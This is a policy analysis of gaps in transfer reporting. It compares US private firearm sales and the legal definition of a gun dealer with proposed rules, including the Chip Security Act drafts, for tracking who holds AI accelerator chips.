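# Private sales as a gap in transfer reporting: evidence from firearms and its bearing on AI chips

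## What transfer reporting is and how private sales escape it

Transfer reporting is a legal duty to tell an authority that a particular item has passed from one holder to another. For example, when a motor vehicle changes hands, the seller or buyer notifies a registry. A transfer can be a sale, gift, inheritance, lease or any other change in who owns or holds an item, though each law defines which transfers it covers.

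Laws that track controlled goods usually place their duties on licensed dealers, who must hold a government licence, check buyers and keep records. Dealers are easier to regulate because they are comparatively few, have premises an inspector can visit, and can lose their licence. A private sale is one in which the seller is not a licensed dealer, so fewer of these duties apply, or none. The United States has regulated firearms sales this way since 1968, and most of what is known about the resulting gap comes from there. The same gap could open if governments start to track the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence.

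### One gun, sold twice

The Gun Control Act of 1968 requires anyone in the business of making, importing or selling guns to hold a federal licence. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), part of the Justice Department, enforces the Act. Suppose a woman walks into a gun shop to buy a pistol, in a state that adds no requirements of its own to federal law.

A dealer's sale starts with Form 4473. According to ATF's *Revising Firearms Transaction Record, "Form 4473"* (2026), the dealer fills in section A, which identifies the gun, and the customer fills in section B, which establishes whether she may have it. The underlying regulation, ATF's *Firearms transaction record*, requires the gun's maker, model, calibre and serial number, as well as the buyer's name, address, date and place of birth, and her certification that no law bars her from having a gun. She also attests,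 under criminal penalty, that she is the "actual buyer". The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Gun Policy* (2025) connects this requirement with people who buy guns for someone else.

Next the dealer checks the buyer's government-issued photo identification and, unless an exception applies, runs a background check, which is a query about whether the buyer is barred from having the item. The query goes to the Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) National Instant Criminal Background Check System (NICS). According to ATF, an average of 91 percent of transactions in 2022–2024 got an instant response. "Proceed" lets the sale go ahead and "denied" stops it. If the response is "delayed", the dealer waits, and may hand over the gun after three business days without a denial, according to ATF's *Firearms Questions and Answers*. The dealer then signs the form and keeps it.

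Dealers don't ordinarily send ATF a copy of that form. They keep it until the business closes permanently, and the owner then has 30 days to deliver the records to the agency. To trace a gun recovered by police, ATF follows the serial number from the manufacturer to the dealer, then gets the buyer's name from the dealer's form. The agency ran 614,995 such traces in fiscal year 2024, and about 464,000 identified a purchaser, according to ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026).

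Two years later the woman sells the pistol to a man who answered her advert and lives in the same state. Neither has a licence. There is no Form 4473 this time, no identity check, no query to NICS and no record. ATF states in an online answer about sales between unlicensed people, last reviewed in 2022, that the federal Gun Control Act doesn't require a record of the sale or a dealer's involvement.

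Some rules still apply to a private sale. The woman may not sell if she has reason to believe that the law bars the man from having a gun. She also may not hand the pistol directly to someone from another state; she would have to send it to a licensed dealer in the buyer's state, who would then carry out the transfer with the usual formalities. ATF's *Best Practices* (2013), a leaflet for private sellers, encourages them to use a dealer even when they don't have to, or at least to look at the buyer's identification, but it labels all of this as advice. She cannot run the background check herself because only licensees may query NICS (Cohen and Long, 2025, *Firearms*), so her duty not to sell to a prohibited buyer depends on what she happens to know about a stranger.

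If police later find the pistol on the man, they can trace it only as far as her, because ATF's records end at the first retail buyer. ATF notes in its 2026 proposal that older guns are harder to trace partly because licensees' records do not cover resales. Detectives can ask her who answered the advert, but she may not remember.

Some states have closed part of this gap with universal background check laws, which extend checks to most private gun sales, usually by routing them through a licensed dealer. Surveys of gun owners have tried to measure how many guns still change hands without a check. Whether to call the gap a "loophole" is a long-standing political dispute, and the Congressional Research Service notes that opponents of wider checks expect them to be costly and ineffective.

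### Check, record and report

Arguments about private gun sales tend to confuse checks, records and reports, which the law can require separately. A check determines whether the buyer may have the item. A record is what the seller writes down and keeps. A report goes to an authority and identifies who has the item now. The shop sale above involved a check and a record but no report of the transfer.

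Rules can require a record of a transfer without a background check, or a check without a lasting record. A licensed collector of old firearms must log each acquisition and disposal but, according to ATF, need not run a background check on the buyer. ATF's proposals of May 2026 would add to the regulations a voluntary service in which a dealer runs a check for two private parties without taking the gun into stock. The dealer would keep the form for only 90 days after an ordinary check, or five years after a denial, and the form would not count among the shop's required records. ATF argues that keeping the form longer would raise privacy worries and lead private sellers to skip the check. That may well be right about gun owners, and other schemes that attach a lasting record to a check could have the same problem.

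US gun law does require true reports in a few marginal cases. Dealers must tell ATF of a theft or loss within 48 hours of discovering it. If a customer takes a second handgun within days of the first, the dealer must report it by the close of the day of the second sale. The archived guidance page *Conduct of Business* illustrates this rule with a shop that opens only at weekends. Before shipping a gun to a buyer who never appears in person, a dealer must send a copy of the form to the chief law enforcement officer where the buyer lives.

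The only full system of transfer reports covers a small class of weapons. Under the National Firearms Act of 1934, owners of machine guns, silencers, short-barrelled rifles and a few other items must register them with the federal government, and register them again whenever ownership changes, including through private sales. But in October 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop broadly enforcing registration for silencers, short-barrelled rifles, short-barrelled shotguns and certain other guns, as Williams (2026) reported in *Justice Department eases federal registration requirements for silencers, short-barreled rifles*.

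For ordinary guns, federal law bars a national registry. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Federal Gun Registry Prohibitions and ATF Record Retention Requirements* (2024) identifies four separate provisions:

- A spending ban stops ATF from centralising dealers' sales records. Congress first attached it for fiscal year 1979 to block a proposed rule that would have had dealers send in quarterly reports of their sales, and later made it permanent.
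- The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 forbids any regulation that sets up a system for registering firearms, their owners or their transactions.
- The Brady Act of 1993, which created the background check, forbids the use of check data to build a registry, except of people whom the law bars from having guns.
- A further spending condition requires the FBI to destroy identifying information on approved buyers within 24 hours.

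ATF does hold about 1.3 billion images of records from closed dealers. Staff can search them by serial number but not by name. *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable* (Parsons, 2026), an article from the gun-control group Everytown, attributes this limit to the ban. Several states keep their own registries.

Because of the ban, there is no federal file of who holds which gun, so nobody can compare the transfers that happened with those that owners reported. Researchers have relied on surveys, traces, counts of checks and undercover purchases. Most of that work is about checks, and a figure about checks does not convert directly into a figure about reports. When a law-abiding owner sells to a law-abiding neighbour, skipping the check does not undermine its purpose, since the buyer would have passed, but skipping the report leaves the wrong holder in the authority's file, and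 the error persists through later sales. A missed report, unlike a missed check, can be discovered when the next owner reports buying from someone the file never listed as a holder.

People also have different motives for avoiding checks and reports. Someone who would fail a check has a strong reason to avoid it, since failing would stop the sale. A report need not stop the sale, and people who neglect it may only be avoiding paperwork. For reporting, the gun evidence can therefore show only how people without a licence behave when the law requires them to bring a third party into a private deal.

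### What an AI accelerator is

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for AI computing. The most familiar kind is the data-center GPU. GPUs (graphics processing units) were first made to render images, and researchers began the current era of AI by using them to train AI systems around 2010–2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Gaming graphics cards are GPUs too, but the paper uses "AI chips" only for high-end, data-center-grade parts.

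Such chips reach buyers in several forms. The simplest is a card that plugs into a standard slot in an ordinary server. It fits in a shoebox, and one person can post it. More powerful versions come as modules that bolt onto a baseboard, often eight to a board, with fast links between them. A module is of little use without a matching board. Manufacturers add processors, memory, networking and power supplies to the loaded baseboard to make an eight-GPU server, which can weigh more than a hundred kilograms. Racks are larger still. Nvidia is the leading designer of these chips, and its GB200 NVL72 rack joins 72 GPUs in a single liquid-cooled cabinet.

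The form in which chips are sold matters because a reporting rule has to specify which object it covers. Gun law treats the frame or receiver, the part that houses the firing mechanism, as a firearm in its own right. Cohen and Long note that for rifles such as the AR-15, whose receiver splits in two, ATF counts the lower half. A chip rule could cover the module, the board or the whole server. If it covered only servers, an owner could remove the modules and sell them individually without reporting the sales. If it covered modules, the sale of one rack might require 72 entries.

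Governments want to know who holds these chips because large-scale AI development often takes thousands of them working together. Sastry and colleagues argue that this scale makes hardware the easiest ingredient of AI to govern. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, chips are physical objects that officials can count, and they come from a very concentrated supply chain. The United States and other countries already restrict exports of these chips. But officials assess only the buyer named in the licence application, and the chips can change hands afterwards. Diversion occurs when a controlled item reaches a user or place that its authorised sale did not allow. An authority that learned of each transfer would have a better chance of noticing diversion and of estimating who has enough computing power to train a large model.

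Sastry and colleagues list an international registry of AI chips as one option, though the paper's many contributors differed on which options were desirable. Some current bills and proposals would also create some kind of reporting duty. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such governance, which is sensible for privacy and cost. But a chip rule might then deliberately leave out small holders, including many of the people who would sell a card or a server only once.

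### Three ways for a transfer to go missing

A transfer may go unreported because it is exempt. The woman who sold her pistol to a man from the same state broke no law and concealed nothing; federal law required no check or paperwork. A chip rule that bound only manufacturers and registered distributors would likewise exempt a company selling its old servers. Closing this gap would require changing the rule's scope, because better enforcement has no effect on sales that break no rule.

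A rule may instead cover the transfer but be ignored by the parties. If the woman had lived in a state with a universal background check law and still sold the pistol in a car park, the sale would have left just as little paperwork, but she would have committed an offence. Widening a rule can therefore turn exempt sales into illegal ones without making them any more visible. How many people comply depends on whether they know about the duty, how burdensome it is, and how likely a violation is to be discovered.

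Someone may also report a transfer falsely. In a straw purchase of a gun, a person who can pass the checks buys it for a hidden buyer. The dealer follows the rules and the form is complete, but it names the wrong person. Similarly, a company might sign for a shipment of AI servers that it plans to pass to a customer it never names. Extending the rule to private sellers would not help here, because the false statement is made in a sale the rule already covers. The remedy is to check whether the named holder really has the goods, and a false report at least gives investigators a name to start from.

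Worries about AI chip transfers usually focus on individual brokers and one-off resales. A broker arranges a sale between others, often without owning the goods. A broker might find a buyer for forty used cards, for example, or a university laboratory might sell its old eight-GPU server to a start-up. The questions are whether a notification rule would cover such deals, whether people who trade once or twice in their lives would obey it, and whether their reports would be true. The answers matter in proportion to the computing power involved, which analysts count in H100-equivalents, one being the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 GPU. A rule could miss most small sellers and still account for nearly all the chips, or it could catch every small seller and lose far more capacity to a few large buyers with false paperwork.

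## Where statutes and rules draw the line between occasional sellers and dealers

Under federal law, a gun seller needs a dealer's licence only if she is "engaged in the business" of dealing in firearms. An occasional seller does not need one. A seller who wrongly concludes that she doesn't need a licence risks up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000 and the loss of the right to own guns, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama noted in *Butler v. Bondi* (2025).

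Congress used the phrase "engaged in the business" in 1968 without defining it, defined it in 1986, and broadened the definition in 2022. ATF tried to make the definition more concrete with a 2024 rule, which the courts have since struck down.

### From livelihood to profit

Under the Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986, a dealer was someone who devoted "time, attention, and labor" to dealing in guns as a regular course of trade, through repeated purchase and resale, "with the principal objective of livelihood and profit". Congress excluded people who make occasional sales to improve a personal collection or for a hobby, or who sell all or part of their collection. ATF copied the definition into its regulations in 1988 but chose not to add examples because it thought the wording was clear enough.

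The word "livelihood" weakened the definition because a man with a full-time job who bought and resold guns at weekends could argue that he did not live off them. The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act of 2022 removed that argument. A dealer's aim now only has to be "to predominantly earn a profit", which Congress defined as seeking mainly financial gain rather than, say, improving or liquidating a personal collection. The Act kept the rest of the definition, including the exclusions for hobbyists and collectors.

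In its *Comment on Proposed Rule on "Revising Regulations Defining 'Engaged in the Business'"* (2026), Everytown traces Congress's change to the definition partly to a 2019 shooting spree in Midland and Odessa, Texas. After failing a background check at a licensed dealer, the gunman bought a rifle from an unlicensed seller he found online and shot 32 people, seven of whom died. Prosecutors convicted the seller of unlicensed dealing, and he was sentenced by January 2021, well before Congress changed the wording, so the old definition was broad enough to punish him afterwards. The better argument for the reform is that a clearer definition might have led sellers like him to get a licence and run checks before anyone was shot.

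### The 2024 rule

ATF's rule, which took effect on 20 May 2024, added presumptions to the new definition. A presumption tells a decision-maker to treat one fact as established once someone has proved certain others, unless the person concerned produces evidence against it. ATF confined these to civil and administrative cases, such as those over licences or the forfeiture of guns. It would presume that a person was in the business if he:

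- resold a gun, or offered to, while letting buyers know that he could get and sell more;
- repeatedly resold guns within 30 days of buying them, or within a year if they were new, like new in their original packaging, or of the same make and model;
- repeatedly traded in guns that nobody may lawfully have, such as stolen ones, or did so through straw purchasers or sham businesses;
- used to be a licensed dealer and was selling off his old stock, with some exceptions.

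Seven other kinds of conduct raised a presumption that the seller intended to make a profit. They included advertising guns repeatedly, renting a table at a gun show, keeping accounts of profits and losses, and taking card payments through a business service. ATF set no minimum number of sales, so even a single sale could require a licence if the seller had also offered to supply more.

Texas, three other states, four advocacy groups and one individual sued, and in June 2024 a federal court in Texas barred ATF from enforcing the rule against them. The judge objected that the presumptions made gun owners prove their innocence. Courts in Kansas and Alabama refused similar requests that year, but in September 2025 the Alabama court set the rule aside, holding that ATF had defined dealing more broadly than Congress had.

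By then a new administration had ordered a review of gun regulations. In May 2026 ATF published *Revising Regulations Defining "Engaged in the Business" as a Dealer in Firearms* (2026), a proposal to drop all the presumptions and rely on the statute's wording. On 12 June 2026, while the public was still commenting, the Texas court vacated the 2024 rule for everyone. The Justice Department asked the court to narrow the order so that the replacement could go ahead, and ATF has since appealed. *Cekada Explains ATF's Appeal of 'Engaged in the Business' Rule Decision* (Knighton, 2026) reports remarks by ATF's director, Robert Cekada, who said the agency appealed because it wants to keep some practical parts of the rule, such as the definitions of "purchase" and "sale" and the guidance for auctioneers and for dealers who are closing down. In October ATF was still reviewing comments on the proposal.

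None of this changes the statute, so unlicensed dealing remains a crime, and ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* predicts no effect on trafficking prosecutions. The Fifth Circuit's decision in *United States v. Deare* on 19 November 2026 raises a more basic challenge. Jeremiah Deare was serving 97 months for conspiring to deal without a licence and for false statements in dealers' records. The appeals court held that the Second Amendment's text covers gun sales, and it sent the case back to the trial court without deciding whether the licence requirement is constitutional. It also left open Deare's argument that the statutory phrase is too vague to enforce. The Second Amendment argument would not carry over to computer hardware because it concerns a right to arms, but a vagueness argument could.

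No wave of new licences followed the presumptions, but the licence counts don't measure how many people stopped selling. According to ATF, applications for an ordinary dealer's licence fell from 7,445 in fiscal year 2021 to 4,350 in 2024 and 4,160 in 2025, and the number of licensed dealers fell from 52,993 to 46,072 over the same years. ATF also found no civil case in which its staff had cited a presumption. Everytown replies that some unlicensed sellers may have stopped selling instead of applying, and that the presumptions were meant to make cases unnecessary by letting sellers know beforehand how the law applied to them. ATF accepts that some sellers may have held back and could now resume. Applications had been falling for years before the rule, and within weeks of its start the injunction had blocked the rule in four states, including Texas.

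### Three sellers

A collector who sells forty guns in one weekend to raise money needs no licence under either the 1986 or the 2022 wording, because Congress exempted the sale of a personal collection of any size. The 2024 rule kept the exemption for someone who liquidates a collection without restocking, but ATF narrowed the word "collection" to exclude guns kept mainly for personal protection. If a dozen of the forty were pistols he had bought to defend his home, he lost the express exemption for those, although he still wouldn't have been a dealer unless he had also bought guns to resell. ATF now considers that definition too narrow.

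A seller who calls the guns a collection can still be in business as a dealer. ATF cites a defendant, Brenner, who claimed to be liquidating his own guns. An appeals court found that he was in business, based on how often and where he sold, his profit margins, his secrecy, and his descriptions of some guns as "coming in" and others as "brand new".

The second seller has an office job. In one month he buys five pistols, resells each for $100 more than he paid, and plans to continue. Before 2022 he could have argued that $500 was not a livelihood. The sponsors of the 2022 Act had people like him in mind, and under the present wording he very probably needs a licence, because he repeatedly buys and resells guns for profit. ATF gives the example of a person who buys ten handguns of one model to resell and starts selling them at a flea market three days later. ATF considers that person to be in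 business even if he sells only two. Under the 2024 rule, the office worker's resales within 30 days would have immediately raised the presumption, and he would have had to produce some evidence against it. Without the rule, the government has to show from the same facts that he is in business.

ATF's rule protected occasional trades to improve a collection, but some gun owners doubted that the protection would hold. Don Butler, a retired engineer in Alabama, wanted to sell or trade a .22 magnum pistol that didn't suit him for self-defence, and a friend had offered him a 9mm for it. He held back because he often told buyers that he might have other guns available, which was close to the wording of a presumption in the rule that a seller is a dealer. His fellow plaintiff David Glidewell, who expected to trade about once a year, was also afraid. They gave their sworn accounts in support of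 a lawsuit that the National Rifle Association had joined, so they aren't a neutral sample, but the accounts do show how a rule meant to clarify the law could worry people it wasn't aimed at.

An heir who inherits twelve rifles from her father and sells them all is legally the easiest case. She never bought them, so her sales are not "purchase and resale" under either version of the statute, and the 2024 rule expressly exempted the sale of inherited guns. She would count as a dealer only if she spent the proceeds on more guns to sell.

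A dealer who gives up or loses his licence is harder to classify because he bought his stock to resell. Everytown describes a "fire-sale loophole" in which the former dealer moves the stock into his personal collection and sells it without background checks. The 2024 rule gave him 30 days to dispose of it, after which he could sell only occasionally, and only to licensed dealers. ATF now considers a permanent restriction too strict for someone who keeps twenty guns in good faith and sells one or two years later. It argues that the statute already forbids a rapid sell-off. Even if it does, an investigator would have to prove what the former dealer intended, whereas under the 2024 rule the origin of the guns was enough to start a case.

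### Transfers the law leaves out

Gifts fall outside the definition of dealing because the giver makes no money, and inheritances because the heir bought nothing. The 2024 rule also protected occasional sales to relatives and to licensed dealers. A gun sold to a dealer returns to stock that the dealer must record. The rule exempted court-ordered sales because the owner has not chosen to sell. It also exempted auctioneers who sell an estate's guns on commission without buying them or taking possession of them. ATF proposes to keep the auctioneer exemption because it matches the advice it has given for decades.

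Loans differ from sales because the holder changes but the owner does not. The federal ban on handing a gun directly to someone from another state has exceptions for guns left to an heir and for guns lent or rented for temporary sporting use. State universal background check laws commonly exempt gifts between close relatives and short loans at a shooting range or on a hunt. The usual reasons are that relatives know one another's history and that a borrowed gun soon goes back to its owner. ATF explains more generally that Congress did not want to burden law-abiding citizens unduly and left non-commercial sales within a state mainly to the states.

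These reasons concern profit, danger and inconvenience, not whether an authority knows who holds the item. A pistol that a father gives his son is as hard to trace as one he sells to a stranger. The exemption makes sense in a licensing law, because a father who makes one gift is not running a business. In a reporting law, the same exemption would leave errors in the record of who holds each item without serving the record's purpose. Exempting a weekend loan would do less harm, because the owner gets the item back and can answer for it in the meantime, but exempting a three-year loan would leave the record wrong about the holder for three years.

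### Counting, profit and activity

Gun law defines a dealer mostly by purpose. State car-dealer laws often use a count instead, as do laws that require websites to identify high-volume sellers. Florida presumes that a person who buys or sells three or more vehicles in twelve months is a dealer, while Texas lets a person sell up to four a year without a licence if the vehicles are registered in his name. Someone who sells four of his own cars in a year is therefore presumed to be a dealer in Florida but needs no licence in Texas. Legislators have to choose the threshold, because no fact about car sales determines the right number.

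An annual sales limit misses people who stop one sale short of it each year or spread their sales among relatives. It also wrongly catches heirs and collectors unless the law exempts them, and officials then have to examine motives to apply the exemption. Officials also need a way to count sales. States can count car sales, including private ones, because ownership of a car passes through an official title record. There is no such record for ordinary guns. If Congress had set a limit of five guns a year, ATF would still have had to discover the sales one by one, through adverts, informants or traces. A sales limit is easiest to apply where transfers are already reported, which makes it an awkward way to decide who has to report.

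The profit test handles the heir and the collector better. It misses large sales made for some other purpose, such as the forty guns, because it depends on why people sell, not how much. Congress closed one such gap by dropping the need to prove profit when someone regularly buys and disposes of guns for crime or terrorism. The test can also cover a small trader whose sales matter little. Its main difficulty is proof, since intent has to be inferred from conduct and the same five sales may be a hobby or a business.

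US arms-export law has a third kind of test, based on the activity itself. Part 129 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) requires arms brokers to register with the State Department and pay a fee, and it sets no minimum number of deals. Brokering means acting on someone else's behalf to help bring about a sale or other transfer of arms, so a person can be a broker without owning the arms. ATF notes that the duty to register is separate from the dealer's licence and from the definition of being "engaged in the business".

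An activity test covers middlemen, whom a test based on purchase and resale misses. It also avoids disputes about whether one deal is enough. But the test is so broad that a person who makes a single introduction for a fee may have to register like a full-time arms broker, and the regulations also treat financing, insuring or shipping as brokering. The definition excludes deals that stay entirely inside the United States and owners who sell their own goods. A register based on this test would therefore list many of the people who arrange foreign sales but very few owners.

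### A vague standard or a bright number

ATF describes the federal gun test as "a standard, not a rule", with clear cases on either side but no exact line between them. The main argument for leaving it vague is that the number of guns sold can be misleading, since someone who sells two may be starting a business and someone who sells fifty may be clearing out a house. A vague standard is also harder to game, because a trafficker could stay under a limit of five guns a year by selling four. Courts already have ways of applying the standard. The Fifth Circuit's model instructions tell jurors to consider the quantity and frequency of sales, where and how they took place, the seller's behaviour, the prices, the kind of guns and the seller's intent.

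But a list like that helps a jury judge past sales much more than it helps a seller decide whether he needs a license. Prosecutors must show that an unlicensed dealer knew his conduct was unlawful, so someone who is honestly confused should not go to prison. That protection also gives bolder sellers a reason not to learn exactly what the law requires. The uncertainty may therefore discourage the wrong people, since cautious sellers like Butler stop trading altogether.

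A fixed sales threshold lets everyone know in advance who counts as a dealer, without an inquiry into the seller's motives. Its defenders can prefer it for that reason even if they accept that the number is arbitrary, as speed limits are. But some sellers would evade the rule by staying just below the threshold, harmless bulk sellers would exceed it, and sales that leave no record would be hard to count. Congress has never adopted a threshold for guns, and ATF treats that as a deliberate choice to define dealers by effort and intent rather than by number of sales.

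The 2024 presumptions were meant to combine fixed thresholds with some flexibility. A seller could compare his conduct with periods of 30 days and one year, but he could still argue that his case was different. ATF now argues that the presumptions were either pointless or improper. In its view, the listed conduct was already enough to support a finding against a seller who offered no explanation, so a presumption that only required him to produce evidence added nothing, and one that did more would have relieved the government of its burden of proof. This argument is sound for court proceedings, but it doesn't answer Everytown's point about guidance, because people who sell guns at weekends don't read appeal decisions to find out what supports a finding. The courts' main objection was that ATF had gone beyond the statute, which a legislature could avoid by writing the presumptions into the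 statute.

The choice of threshold also depends on what sellers must do once they cross it. A gun seller who crosses it has to apply for a licence, pay fees, check buyers, keep records and admit inspectors. Butler and Glidewell both said that they lacked the means to do this. If sellers only have to send a short notice with a serial number and the new holder's name, it matters much less that the rule sometimes covers an heir. A clear and fairly low threshold, or none at all, is therefore easier to defend for reporting than for licensing.

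### Two servers and a broker

Suppose that a woman sells two used eight-GPU servers a year, and that a broker arranges such sales without ever taking title, that is, without becoming the owner. Applied to AI chips by analogy, the tests give these answers:

| Test | Seller of two servers a year | Broker who never takes title |
|---|---|---|
| Livelihood and profit (guns, 1986–2022) | Covered if she regularly buys servers to resell and does it mainly for a living | Not covered, since he buys and resells nothing |
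| Predominantly profit (guns, since 2022) | Covered if she regularly buys to resell; exempt if she is selling servers that she bought to use | Not covered, for the same reason |
| Presumptions of the 2024 gun rule | Presumed a dealer if she repeatedly resells within 30 days, or within a year where the servers are new or of the same model | Probably not covered, if he only arranges the sale for a commission |
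| A limit of five sales a year | Exempt if the law counts servers; covered if it counts chips, of which she sells sixteen | Depends on whether arranging a sale counts as making one |
| Brokering activity (arms exports) | Not covered, since she sells her own goods | Covered from his first deal, unless it stays within the United States |

Whether the seller counts as a dealer depends on why she bought the servers and on whether the law counts her sales in servers or in modules. Neither has much to do with how much computing power she sells. If she ran her own models on the servers and is now upgrading, she resembles the collector. So does a company that bought ten thousand chips for its own use and sells them all in a week. The profit test would exempt that company but cover a trader who buys and resells two servers every year.

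Tests based on ownership are poorly suited to brokers. A broker may know both parties and the destination better than anyone else and still resemble the exempt auctioneer, who neither buys the goods nor takes possession of them. A test based on activity would cover him, but from his registration an authority would learn only that he is a broker, not which servers had moved or to whom, unless the law also required him to report each deal.

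A legislature can avoid most of these difficulties by attaching the duty to the item, as the National Firearms Act does for machine guns, so that whoever owns it must report when it changes hands. It would then not matter whether the woman is in business or what the broker owns. But the duty would also fall on people who may sell one server in their lives and have never heard of the law.

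## Who would have to report an AI chip transfer under current bills and proposals

No US federal law requires anyone to report a transfer of AI chips within the country. If a start-up in Ohio sells a used eight-GPU server to a laboratory in Texas, neither has to notify any authority, whether the start-up sells one server a year or a thousand. Existing duties begin when chips leave the country. The Chip Security Act, the bill in Congress closest to a chip notification rule, would add duties for chips abroad but would not affect the sale from Ohio to Texas.

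### What export law counts as a transfer

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 governs exports of most goods that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers it. For physical goods, the Act covers three kinds of event:

- An export is the sending or taking of an item out of the United States, whether in a shipping container or a suitcase.
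- A reexport is the sending or taking of an item from one foreign country to another.
- An in-country transfer is a change in the end use or end user of an item within one foreign country.

None of these depends on a sale. A company that ships servers to its own data centre in Singapore has exported them, even though it still owns them.

If the Texas laboratory later sells its server to a company in Singapore and ships it there, the shipment is an export. If the Singapore company then sells the server to a Malaysian firm and ships it on, that shipment is a reexport, and US rules can still apply because American technology went into the chips. If the Malaysian firm sells the server to another company in Malaysia that will run it, the sale is an in-country transfer because the end user has changed. If the firm instead sells the server to a finance company and leases it back, the sale is not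 an in-country transfer, because the end user and the use stay the same. A change of owner matters under export law only if the item's location, end user or use changes too.

Whether any of these steps requires a licence depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the use. Unlike gun law, export law makes no general exception for people who sell only occasionally, so someone who ships a single card to a restricted destination needs a licence just as Nvidia would.

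Apart from any licence requirement, exporters have to report most commercial shipments before they leave the country. The exporter or an agent files an electronic declaration that identifies the parties, the goods, their value and the destination. They generally must file one if the shipment needs a licence or if goods of one type are worth more than $2,500. A single data-center GPU usually costs far more than that, so a student who sells one to a buyer in Singapore normally has to file. The declaration doesn't have to include the chip's serial number, so it is of little use for tracking a particular chip later.

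Nobody files an equivalent declaration for a reexport or an in-country transfer. BIS may learn of either from a licence application, if a licence is required and the parties apply for it, or from a report required as a condition of an earlier licence. Otherwise the US government receives no record of the Malaysian sale, even if the sale is legal.

Inside the United States, a seller's only relevant duty is not to sell a chip knowing that the buyer is about to export it illegally. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so the seller cannot ignore obvious signs. Private gun sellers have much the same duty, with the same weakness that it depends on what the seller knows.

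### From a registry to notification

Researchers proposed closing this gap before Congress took it up. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, proposed a registry of AI chips. In 2024, the research organisation Convergence Analysis examined a policy of registering chips and reporting their transfers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), also by Grunewald and Fist, called for sellers or owners to notify the government of exports, reexports and transfers of ownership.

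Adding ownership to the list would extend reporting to the Malaysian firm's sale to the finance company, which export law does not cover. It would also cover the sale from Ohio to Texas if the duty applied inside the United States. If the duty applied only to chips that had already gone abroad, domestic resales would remain unrecorded, and a smuggler could buy chips in the United States before shipping any overseas.

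Any such rule would also have to specify who must file the report. The seller is easier to find because the previous transfer report names them, but the buyer has more reason to want an accurate record if an inspector might visit. If both had to file, officials could spot a sale that only one had reported. None of these versions would require a report from a broker who never owns the chips, but that would matter little if the buyer and seller both filed, because the authority would still learn of the transfer.

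### The 2025 draft and the licence holder

The Chip Security Act would rely on verification rather than a registry of sales. The House bill, from May 2025, is led by the Republican Bill Huizenga and the Democrat Bill Foster. It would mainly require AI chips sent abroad to have a "chip security mechanism", meaning a way to verify that they have not been diverted. The mechanism could be an audit of the data centre, a company's attestation that it can account for all its chips, or software that checks a chip's location. In a "ping" check, the chip responds to a message from a trusted server at a known place, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be.

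That requirement comes with a duty to report. The bill as introduced, reproduced on congress.wiki, gave Commerce 180 days to impose the duty. Three months later, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025), a version drafted for that year's defence bill, allowed one year. Both texts place the duty on each person who has received a licence "or other authorization" to export or reexport a covered chip, or to transfer one within a foreign country. That person must promptly tell BIS on obtaining "credible information" that the chip is not at the location given in the licence application, has gone to a different user, or has been tampered with.

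This duty to report arises when something has gone wrong, so an ordinary sale does not trigger it. For example, a distributor might have a licence to send 800 chips to a cloud company in Malaysia. Two years later the cloud company has surplus capacity and sells 80 of the chips to a local start-up through a broker. The broker has no authorisation of his own, so he does not have to report the sale, and neither does the cloud company unless it obtained one. The distributor must report the sale if it gets credible information about it, but it may have had no contact with the cloud company since delivery.

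The security mechanism is supposed to supply the missing information. If the start-up moved the chips to another country, a location check should reveal it, and the distributor or the chip's designer could report the move. A check that shows only location would miss a sale between two tenants of the same data centre. An audit might catch that sale, but only if Commerce chose audits as the mechanism and the auditor compared the chips on the racks with the names in the licence.

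This draft is better read as not requiring a private seller to report chips shipped to a country where no licence is needed, even if the buyer later diverted them. It refers to a person who has "received" an authorisation and to the location and user "specified in the application" for it, and a seller who needed no licence would not have applied. Some doubt remains because "other authorization" could include the standing permission in export rules to send many goods to friendly countries without individual approval.

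Huizenga's draft would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current end user of each covered chip, and require licence holders to supply information for it. This would be a kind of registry, but the drafters had not settled its scope. They left a bracketed note after the clause: "What is the record that is required to be maintained?"

### The 2026 draft and anyone involved in the sale

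Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), offered in June 2026, is a longer text for the next defence bill. It keeps the security mechanism but changes who might have to report, and about what.

The draft now leaves it to Commerce whether to impose a notification duty. Within a year of enactment, Commerce must issue a final rule that "may include a reporting requirement". If it does, someone would have to tell BIS whenever a security mechanism cannot rule out that a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or another that Commerce adds. The draft allows reasonable time to check or repair a faulty mechanism first. Unlike the earlier draft, it does not limit the duty to licence holders. Commerce must instead seek public comment on guidance that would clarify "the categories of persons subject to this requirement",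 so it is unclear from the draft whether private resellers would have to report.

The 2026 draft also has a narrower trigger for reporting. The 2025 draft required a report when a chip reached any user other than the approved one. Under the 2026 draft, a sale from one Malaysian company to another would require a report only if the mechanism could no longer confirm that the chip had stayed away from a destination of concern. If location checks still placed the chip in Kuala Lumpur, nobody would have to report the new holder.

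The record of chips is still in the draft, and is also optional, but Commerce could ask far more people for the information to fill it. It could require answers from "any person involved in" a covered chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer. "Licensed" applies only to "transfer", so a woman who sells her own server to a foreign buyer is involved in its sale whether or not she has a licence. A broker who introduces the two parties is very probably involved too, although he never owns the server. Here the draft goes further than federal gun law, which generally leaves out both private sellers and brokers.

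However, this duty only requires people to answer questions, so Commerce has to know whom to ask. If a chip stops responding to location checks, officials can start with the designer and then question the distributor and the first buyer, but they will reach the broker only if one of them names him. Detectives tracing a gun have the same problem once they reach the first retail buyer, although officials tracing a chip could compel each person they find to answer. The draft treats any violation as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, under which a wilful offence can bring up to twenty years in prison.

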